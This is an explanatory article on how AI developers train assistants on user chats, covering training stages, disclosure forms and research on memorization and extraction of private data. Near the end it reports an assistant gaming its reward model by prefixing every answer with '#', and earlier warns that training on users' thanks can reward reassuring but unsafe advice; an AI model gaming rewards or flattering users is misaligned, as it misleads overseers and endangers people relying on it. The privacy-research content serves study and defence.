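# Risks of training AI assistants on their users' conversations

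## How does a conversation become training data?

Training on user conversations means using people's chats with an AI assistant to adjust later versions of it. An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly estimating the next "token", which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers set most of those numbers in pre-training, when the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. The next group of stages, called post-training, teaches it to answer.

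Developers routinely post-train models on user conversations because these contain real requests, often with some sign of whether the answer was any good. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out.

In an invented example, a 34-year-old named Nadia tells an assistant one evening that she started taking the antidepressant sertraline three weeks ago, that her heart now skips beats at night, and that her husband doesn't know about the pills. The assistant replies that palpitations are usually harmless and suggests less coffee. She presses thumbs-down and rephrases her message, adding her dose and the fact that her mother died of a heart condition at 49. The assistant then brings up the sertraline and the family history, tells her to call her prescriber in the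 morning and ask about an ECG, and lists the symptoms that would require going to hospital at once. She thanks it and closes the window.

### From the chat window to the training set

The developer's servers have to record all of this as it happens, because the model needs the earlier messages to answer the later ones. The log usually holds more than the words. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists feedback, device information, interaction logs and the user's general location among the data the company collects. Nadia's log would also show that she rephrased, stayed in the conversation and said thank you, none of which she meant as a rating. Researchers call such signs implicit feedback.

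Account settings mostly determine which conversations are used for training, but rating a reply can add conversations that those settings would otherwise exclude. If a user who has opted out of training rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. According to *Is my data used for model training?* by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the company likewise stores the whole related conversation for up to five years when someone gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may train models on it. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are excluded unless the user has copied their text into the chat. At Google, feedback from someone who has switched off saved activity includes the last 24 hours of that person's chats, along with any uploads. Nadia's complaint about the coffee advice therefore also makes the details about her dose, her mother and her husband available for training.

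Developers then filter the conversations. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic promises to detach chats from the user's ID automatically and to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI says, less specifically, that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. Detaching a chat from an account removes the account name, but any personal details the user typed remain unless another tool catches them.

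### What each training stage does with the chat

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic method in three stages. Developers fine-tune the model on examples, train a second model to score replies, then use the scores to train the first model further. The whole sequence is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper studies assistants that complete computer code, where a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab or rejects it by typing something else, but the method is the same for chat. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, meaning everything the model reads before it writes, and $y$ is a reply.

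Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given replies to given prompts. Training consists of making a number called the loss smaller, and for one example the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the reply, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$, given the prompt and the reply so far. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 99% adds 0.01. The objective is literally to copy the reply, since the loss reaches zero only when the model would reproduce all of it word for word with certainty. In practice, developers average the loss over many examples and stop training well before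 it reaches zero.

The natural SFT example from Nadia's chat uses the conversation through her rephrased message as $x$ and the fuller reply as $y$. The sum usually runs over the reply alone, so training doesn't push the model to write Nadia's own messages. This gives her only limited protection, because good replies tend to repeat the facts they respond to, and the target text here includes the sertraline and the mother's death. A developer probably wouldn't want the model to imitate the coffee advice, but could have someone write a better answer to her opening message and train on that.

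The reward model is a separate model, with its own weights $\phi$, that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, $r_\phi(x, y)$. Its usual training material is the preference pair: two replies to one prompt, with a record of which was preferred. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking things from head-to-head comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

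$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over", $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two replies have equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

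Nadia's chat doesn't fit this format well. The two replies she received answer different prompts, since she added information in between. A developer could have the model write a second answer to her opening message and ask a reviewer to choose between the two, or could ignore the mismatch and treat the fuller reply as the winner. Pappu and colleagues describe a version without pairs, in which the reward model learns to give positive scores to outputs that people rated good and negative scores to those they rated bad. Her opening message, the coffee advice and the thumbs-down would then go in together, and training would lower the score for that reply to that message. Her thank-you could count in favour of the fuller reply if the developer treats implicit feedback as a rating. Pappu and colleagues concentrated on the reward model's data because they consider it the part of the pipeline with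 the highest proportion of sensitive material, because people have labelled it and large providers often collect it continuously from their users.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the assistant writes replies of its own and training pushes it towards those that score higher. The objective, which training now makes as large as possible, is

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, \big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

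$\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model being trained writes the reply itself. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from after fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model being trained differs from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over replies that the model being trained writes, and it is zero when the two behave identically. $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that happens to score well.

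This stage uses the prompts and discards the original replies, as Pappu and colleagues point out. Nadia's opening message might therefore serve as a prompt. The model would write new answers to it, perhaps many, and the reward model would score each one. Nothing in the objective specifically rewards matching the wording of the logged chat. Some RL doesn't need this kind of reward model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions RL on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, where software can often check an answer. Nadia's question has no answer key, so the score has to come from human judgement, a model that imitates it, or a model applying written principles.

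Direct preference learning skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on preference pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives each reply a score based on how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the frozen copy is:

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

For one preference pair, the loss is then

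$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s(y_l) - s(y_w)}\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss for a single pair, with $\sigma$ written out and $s$ in place of the reward model's score. The substitution works because, for the model that maximizes the RL objective, the reward equals $s$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A related method, IPO (identity preference optimization), drops the assumption that a score for each reply can replace comparisons between replies. In Nadia's case, training now uses both logged replies to update the assistant's weights directly, making the fuller reply more likely relative to the coffee advice. With a separate reward model, the logged replies would have affected the assistant only through that model's scores.

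### Storage, memory and the other uses of a log

Storing a conversation is different from training on it. A stored chat is a record in a database, which the developer can look up, hand over or erase. Training spreads the chat's influence across the model's weights along with that of everyone else's chats, so the model contains no separate record to erase. This is why Anthropic, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), promises only that chats a user deletes will not be used in future training. Deleting a chat does not change a model that has already trained on it.

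Companies also store conversations they don't train on. Google keeps even a "temporary" chat for 72 hours. If human reviewers have looked at an ordinary chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from the account's history. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days if the user declines training and for five years if the user allows it, which is long enough for a conversation to be available for training several generations of models.

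An assistant's memory feature is different from training. It saves notes or past chats and adds them to the prompt when the same user returns, so if Nadia's assistant asks about her palpitations next week, memory is the likely reason. Memory doesn't change the model's weights, and the notes don't go into other people's chats. OpenAI treats memory and training as separate in its description of Temporary Chat, a mode that keeps a conversation out of chat history, memory and training.

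Developers can also use logs without updating the assistant. They might run old prompts through a new model to see whether its answers have improved, or train a safety classifier, which is a separate model that looks for dangerous or abusive content. Users can easily miss that keeping a chat out of the assistant's training doesn't necessarily keep it out of other models' training. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, Anthropic may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, whether or not the user has allowed training. Google lists updating safety classifiers and model filters among its purposes for processing chats.

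### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledge that they train on users' conversations, but in their public statements about training data, none of them specifies which stage of training uses the conversations.

The most comparable documents are the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish, with enforcement since August 2026. Developers must state whether they trained on interactions with the model itself and whether they trained on data from their other products. They must also specify which products and which kinds of data (text, images and so on), as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The form has no field for the training stage or the number of conversations.

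OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ticks "No" for data from users' interactions with the model and "Yes" for data from interactions with other products, which it lists as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI most likely read the form literally. The summary is dated the day before the model went on the European market, so the public had not yet had conversations with GPT-6 Astra, only with its predecessors. Still, the "No" is misleading if read alone. Two other OpenAI documents are vaguer. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names users as a source of data and describes pre-training and post-training, but says only that different types of information may serve different stages. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also lists users as a source, but gives neither the stage nor the quantity.

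Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has "Yes" in both places. It covers chats that users submit through feedback buttons or otherwise allow the company to use, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. It also lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text, which is about as close as any of these forms comes to naming a training stage. Anthropic doesn't disclose whose prompts and preferences these are, but some presumably come from paid workers, because the company writes in the introduction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it hires crowd workers for "preference selection".

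Anthropic's wording also varies from model to model. The training-data paragraph in that system card, from September 2026, mentions public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data, but not users. On the company's Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists "user data" without qualification for Opus 5.5, but says the mix for Sonnet 5.5 "may also include" data from feedback or data used with the user's permission. An outsider can't tell whether the models' training data differs or the drafting is just loose.

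In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google says it trains on users' chats with Gemini Apps. Elsewhere in the form, it says post-training used instruction data, RL data and human-preference data, but not whether any of this came from the chats. The best clue is in Google's privacy notice, which says reviewers judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to help its models respond better. A logged prompt with a rewritten reply has the form of an SFT example, and adding the original reply makes a preference pair, though Google doesn't mention either use. When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked how Google acquires its data, Google answered, "We acquire data using most of these industry methods", which the centre scored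 zero in its *Google Transparency Report*.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark, Meta ticks "Yes" twice and describes the products concerned only as services "like Facebook and Instagram". On a separate page about its training data, Meta says that people's interactions with its AI features allow "continuous improvement" and that labels on the data may include human ratings. It also says the data may contain names or other details that people gave in those interactions.

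The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the European summaries from A+ to F. Those for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark all get between C and C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. The grades cover the whole form, including copyright and web crawling, so they are only a rough guide to how open developers are about using chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also concluded that privacy policies often lacked essential information. They read the policies of six American developers as they stood in May 2025, and needed at least six separate documents for OpenAI alone.

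Nobody outside these companies can say what would happen to Nadia's chat once it had passed the filters. Her thumbs-down might train a reward model, or it might only bring the chat to a reviewer's attention. It is also unclear whether developers use signals such as rephrasing or a thank-you, and what share of eligible chats they use. Post-training is the reasonable guess, because ratings and rewritten replies are most useful there. But these documents don't rule out training a model to predict whole transcripts as plain text, in which case it would also be trained to predict Nadia's own sentences.

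### Four risks

One risk is leakage from the model, where someone who has never met Nadia prompts the finished assistant and gets back part of what she wrote. Given the right opening, a model can produce a near-copy of a conversation, which Pappu and colleagues call memorization. This can happen even though models don't store text the way a database does, as OpenAI and Anthropic both stress. The danger depends heavily on the training stage, because SFT trains the model to reproduce the logged reply word for word, while RL never uses that reply.

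The stored logs are a separate risk, even if the model memorizes nothing. Collecting chats for training means keeping them longer and letting more people read them. Authorized staff at OpenAI may open users' content to handle legal matters or to improve models. The company advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed or used, but Nadia's chat contains little besides such information.

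Consent is also doubtful. Nadia pressed a button to report a bad answer, and she may not have known that the same click could submit the entire conversation for training. Her husband and her late mother, who are both mentioned in it, did not consent either.

The remaining risk is that training changes the assistant's behavior for the worse, which could happen even if users' privacy were perfectly protected. In the RL objective, $r_\phi$ stands for approval, or a model's estimate of it, and no term measures whether Nadia's heart was all right. If she had been a little less worried that night, she might have thanked the assistant for the coffee advice and gone to bed. Training on her thanks would then have made the model more likely to give the same reassurance to the next person who asked.

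## When does fine-tuning memorize what a user typed?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the logged reply, so it is the first stage to suspect if a conversation leaks from the weights. How much of that text the model has memorized depends partly on how we define memorization.

### What counts as memorization

The strictest definition is verbatim memorization. Researchers test for it by giving the model the start of a training example and checking whether it produces the rest word for word when it picks the most probable token at every step. The match must be long enough to rule out chance, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper also distinguishes memorization, which concerns what the weights contain, from extraction, which concerns what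 the model writes, so a model can have memorized a passage that nobody has extracted.

The 50-token rule works for books and articles, but the sensitive part of a chat is often much shorter. Nadia's dose and her mother's age at death take up only a few tokens.

Exact matching also misses a copy with one changed comma. Approximate memorization allows for small differences, measured by normalized edit distance. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Pappu and colleagues set the limit at 0.1, so a 200-character reply can differ in 20 characters and still count as memorized, even if one of the differences is in a medication dose.

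Neither definition distinguishes memorization from a good guess. If a line of code reads "range(10", any competent model will close the bracket, whether or not it trained on that line. Counterfactual memorization therefore compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on the same data minus the example. The example counts as memorized only if the first model reproduces its ending and the second doesn't. Training a new model for every example takes far too much compute, so Pappu and colleagues used a single control model that had seen none of the examples they tested.

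Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can change the conclusion about memorization. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital discharge summaries, then tried to recover people's names by giving it the text before each name plus the name's first letter. In one count, any name that appeared anywhere in the dataset was a hit. The fine-tuned model produced about 3,640 different names on average over five runs, but the original model produced 3,974 without any fine-tuning on the summaries. Most of these hits were presumably common German names. When the name had to be the right one for that document, the original model found 15 different names and the fine-tuned one found 14 on average, although the fine-tuned model produced them more often. Fine-tuning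 did make the model more confident about the names, but the evidence of leakage is much weaker than the raw counts suggest.

### Canaries and exposure

Researchers can avoid the guessing problem by inventing the secret themselves. A canary is a made-up secret, such as a random number, that a researcher plants in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced canaries along with a measure called exposure:

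$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

$|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of secrets the researcher could have planted. The rank is the planted secret's position when all of them are sorted by the probability the model assigns them, highest first.

Suppose the canary is "my door code is" followed by six random digits. There are a million candidates, and $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is 19.9. If the model assigns the planted code the highest probability, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 19.9 − 0, or about 20 bits. If the code ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. A code the model hasn't learned will typically rank near 500,000, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

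Even maximum exposure doesn't guarantee that the model will output the secret when prompted. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" and found that it ranked first among a billion candidates. Yet the most probable digit after "is" was 0, so someone who typed the opening and took the likeliest continuation would have got the wrong number. They could have found the right one if they were able to score all the candidates.

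The models memorized canaries while they were still improving on unseen text, so stopping training early was not enough to prevent memorization. This finding still matters, although the networks were tiny by today's standards.

Canary results also need careful reading. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes planting canaries in one model, fine-tuning it further on data without them, and applying three tests. The tests could give conflicting results for the same model.

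### The user's message and the reply

The most informative experiments on chat-style training come from OpenAI. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights, to classify customers' questions to a bank. They replaced some of the 10,003 training examples with 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference number. The loss covered only the reply, which always included the number. The customer's message also contained the number in one version, but had "[redacted]" in its place in the other.

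The researchers then hid the number and tested whether the model could recall it. When the number had been missing from the message during training, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances, so at least half the numbers ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the number had been visible, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits, about what chance would give, even after 64 appearances, when the canaries made up 41% of the training set. The model had learned to copy the number from the message. If the researchers put in a different number, it wrote the new one every time.

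The SFT loss may explain why. A pre-trained model can already copy a number from its prompt, so it gives the right digits a high probability from the start and training has little to correct. If the number isn't in the prompt, the model can only reduce the loss by learning to associate the number with the customer's name.

Replies that transform what the user said fall between these extremes. In a related experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a screenshot-reading model to reverse the characters of a code, shift each one four places, and output the result. After four appearances, median exposure was 8.8 bits out of a possible 14.3, whereas plain copying gave roughly 1 to 2 bits. Assistants constantly transform information, as when they work out an age from a birth date or name a condition from its symptoms. These replies probably carry more risk than plain repetition, but we can't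 tell how much more from an experiment with scrambled codes.

This is fairly good news for Nadia. The reply mentions the sertraline and the family history because she had just typed them, so reply-only training mostly rewards copying them from her message. The protection disappears if a fact is in the reply but no longer in the prompt. A filter could cause this by removing a detail from her message but missing it in the reply. A developer could also cause it by cutting off the beginning of a long chat or leaving out saved memory notes the assistant had relied on.

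It also disappears if the loss covers the whole transcript, including Nadia's own sentences, because nothing before them reveals that her mother died at 49. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) trained models this way on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies and recovered users' prompts from the replies. Their models fill in blanks in any order, which makes it unusually easy to recover a prompt from its reply, so the result doesn't apply directly to assistants that write from left to right.

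### Repetition, timing and training settings

Repetition greatly affects memorization when the reply contains something the prompt doesn't. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite emails. Canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4 bits. At 16 appearances they reached the maximum, and the model often wrote out the code without being given any part of it. Each pass over the data adds to the count, so a secret that occurs once in the dataset appears three times in three passes.

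These counts come from a small training set, so they are hard to apply to a large developer. Sixteen copies among about 10,000 examples is one example in 625. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which trained on more than a billion sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, and one inserted once showed no sign of memorization. This suggests that a secret's share of the data matters as well as the number of copies, though Smart Compose was an older and much smaller kind of model, and a modern one might behave differently.

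The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, interacts with timing. For GPT-OSS-20B and canaries that appeared eight times, Schwarzschild and colleagues found these median exposures:

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Gradually reduced | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

If the learning rate is constant, the model has less time to forget examples it sees late in training, but if the rate falls, those examples barely change the weights. Whether the model memorizes a conversation can therefore depend on where shuffling places it in the dataset.

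Higher learning rates generally lead to more memorization. Szep and colleagues found that their model memorized names in document headers only when they raised the learning rate tenfold. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also links higher rates to memorization. It reports that models with all their weights trained started getting worse at predicting unseen text around the third pass through the training data, earlier than models trained with methods that train fewer weights.

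The best known of those methods is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models for ten passes over a set of scientific papers, sampled 1,000 texts from each model, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each paper, the detector classed more than half the texts as paraphrases of training data. With LoRA, it found almost no plagiarism, regardless of the number of copies or the size of the model.

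That gap probably overstates LoRA's protection. Wang and Li used a learning rate ten times the peak rate that Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, used to fully fine-tune GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model Wang and Li tested. Random sampling also shows only what a model writes readily, and could easily miss a secret that the model writes only after the right opening text. The choice of measure clearly matters. Wang and Li trained mainly the final layers and found almost no memorization, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022), who used exposure and membership inference, found the most memorization when they trained only a model's final layer.

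Larger models tend to memorize more, as Carlini and colleagues showed for pre-training in 2022 and Wang and Li found for full fine-tuning. The pattern is less clear in Szep and colleagues' data. Their larger models produced more correct names before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did not consistently increase that number. They also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could recover it, so repetition predicts recovery much less well in messy hospital records than in planted codes.

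Memorization also depends on the kind of text. Wang and Li report that Zeng and colleagues (2023) found much more of it when models trained on dialogue and summarization than on classification or translation, which suggests that chat logs are at higher risk. Unusual details are at greater risk than predictable ones because the model can't work them out from anything else. In the hospital data, fine-tuning made the model leak more names but fewer postcodes, which the original model had mostly been guessing.

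### Other people's data

One person's risk also depends on what other people typed. Borkar and colleagues inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each in only one place, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it for three passes. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets from the web and counted the addresses it produced. A model trained on half the addresses produced 57, while one trained on all of them produced 283. The first tenth of the addresses leaked up to about 7.5 times as often when the other nine tenths were also in the training data.

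Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text. Usually that text contained a similar name, so training on one John's address could make another John's extractable. When the researchers removed the text that overlapped with 177 such addresses and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 became extractable.

Deleting data can have a similar side effect. Borkar and colleagues removed every address that had leaked, retrained from the original model, and found that the same prompts now produced different addresses. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before no new addresses appeared. The newly leaked addresses had been close to leaking before, since they were already relatively predictable to the first model. Retraining without removing anything exposed fewer new addresses, so random variation doesn't explain the whole effect.

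Schwarzschild and colleagues saw something similar with canaries. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits. Numbers that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.3 bits when other canaries appeared more often. A developer who plants a few rare canaries and finds none memorized could therefore be wrong to declare the model safe, because some secrets in real logs recur constantly.

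### How much can a model hold?

A model may not have room to memorize every user's chats. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small models from scratch on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must be memorization. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter and no more, however much data they received. With real text, larger models memorized more about each example, and models trained on larger datasets memorized less. Once the dataset was large enough and free of duplicates, the researchers could extract training text no more often than text the model had never seen.

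At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text, that is roughly one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so the model can't have memorized more than a small fraction of the text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. If a million chats each contained as much unpredictable detail as fifty six-digit codes, the total would be about a billion bits, or 3 to 4% of the model's capacity. Limited capacity therefore does little to prevent the model from memorizing these chats, even though pre-training has already used some of it.

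Estimates of capacity vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method with random labels and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6. The million chats would still fit at the lower figure.

### Does a good assistant have to memorize?

So far memorization has looked like an accident that better training might avoid. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that some of it is necessary. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Feldman defines how far a training method $A$ memorizes the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$ as

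$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The first term is the probability that a model $h$ trained on all the data gets an example's label right. The second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. If these are 95% and 20%, the memorization score is 0.75.

Real data has a long tail: a few common types of case and a great many rare ones. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many types will appear exactly once. Some of them are flukes that will hardly ever come up again. Others make up about one case in $n$, so fitting the single example helps with future cases of the same type. The training method can't tell from one example which kind it has. It must fit the flukes too, or do worse on the rare types that matter. Feldman's main result puts a price on refusing:

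$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{(expected number of one-off examples not fitted)}$$

$\tau_1$ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a type, given that the type appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman's worked example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types, and the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten possible labels, the best method has an error rate of about 15%, and a method that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

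*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tests the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as support, but warns that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

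The argument applies only partly to chats. They do have a long tail. Heart palpitations three weeks into sertraline, with a family history of heart disease, is a rare combination, but other users will bring it up, and a model that learned the right answer from Nadia's chat would serve them better. But Feldman's theorem requires the model to memorize only the label, which here corresponds to the advice, and not the age at which Nadia's mother died.

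The argument also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which rare details will be useful again, but a developer can tell that phone numbers and account numbers won't be. No other user's question has Nadia's phone number as its answer, so removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. The assumption is more plausible for unusual combinations of circumstances, which sometimes make an answer good but can also be enough to identify the person.

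The copying experiments weaken the case further. GPT-OSS-20B fitted the visible reference numbers perfectly, yet its score on Feldman's measure would be close to zero, because a model trained without a given canary would also have copied the number from the prompt. A model can fit a rare reply without memorizing it when the prompt supplies the rare part. Feldman's argument is a good reason to expect methods that suppress all memorization to lose some quality, but it does little to justify leaving identifiers in the data.

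### One chat or fifty

A secret can leak even if a user typed it only once. Each of the addresses in Borkar and colleagues' study appeared in only one place in the training text. Still, the risk is usually modest. In the screenshot experiments, a code that appeared once, with no frequently repeated canaries around it, had a median exposure of 4.1 bits, or a rank of around 1,200 among 20,000 candidates. That is better than chance but far from a leak.

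Suppose instead that Nadia pastes her home address into fifty chats over a year, for cover letters, complaints and delivery problems. Removing duplicate conversations won't help, because the chats are different texts that share one line. Some of them will probably fall in the part of training where the model retains most, and because the address appears in varied contexts, an attacker has more prompts that might extract it. If the loss covers only the replies and every reply copies the address from the message above it, fifty appearances may do little to make the model memorize it. If the loss covers her messages, or a filter has removed the address from the messages but not from the replies, fifty appearances is well above the number that took the canaries to maximum exposure.

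Repetition also makes an address more likely to get past a filter. If a filter misses 5% of addresses, an address typed once has a 5% chance of getting through. If the same address appears in fifty chats and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 92%.

A counterfactual test that removes one conversation at a time can miss memorization caused by repetition. Leaving out any one of the fifty chats would make almost no difference to what the model can reproduce. To detect the memorization, the researcher would have to leave out everything Nadia wrote.

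## Do preference training and reinforcement learning memorize it too?

There are good reasons to expect less leakage from the later stages of post-training. SFT copies the logged reply, whereas RL makes the better of the model's own replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set out how this works in GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The push on reply $i$ depends mainly on its "advantage":

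$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the replies to that prompt. If one reply out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, that reply has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

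The logged reply doesn't appear in this formula, so even a reward model trained on Nadia's chat gives the assistant only a score. Suppose the reward model had somehow learned to give higher scores to replies containing a six-digit code from the logs. The assistant could earn the higher score only by writing that code unprompted, and a random guess would be right one time in a million.

The argument is incomplete because the prompt is still the user's own text, and the model's replies can repeat it. The argument also does not cover direct preference learning, which puts the logged replies back into the assistant's loss.

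### What leaks from each stage

Pappu and colleagues were the first to measure memorization at every stage of RLHF. They used 6,554 short Python programs that Google's Gemini Ultra had written for cryptographic tasks, chosen to resemble sensitive data. The assistant was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and the reward model was smaller.

In 2,992 of the programs, one line opened a file. In 1,489 of these, the researchers replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as a research folder belonging to a "MeganCollins", and labelled the examples good. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. They labelled the other 1,503 bad and left their paths unchanged. For the remaining 3,562 programs, they picked a random line and tested whether the model could reproduce it from the surrounding code.

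Besides applying their edit-distance limit and control model, the researchers excluded lines that closely resembled something in the prompt, since the model could simply copy those. They found these rates:

| Training that used the programs | Lines of code memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then RL | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
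| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

RL didn't transfer the paths to the assistant, although the reward model had learned from the data. That model scored the programs with personal-looking paths well above the others, while a reward model that hadn't trained on them scored the two groups about the same.

Weakening the KL penalty, which keeps the assistant close to its starting point, didn't change this. The assistant began answering every prompt with "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. The reward model had probably learned that comments score well, because they made up 40 to 50% of the lines in the second group of programs, which were all labeled good. The researchers then trained a reward model on the file-path programs alone and still found no memorization in the assistant.

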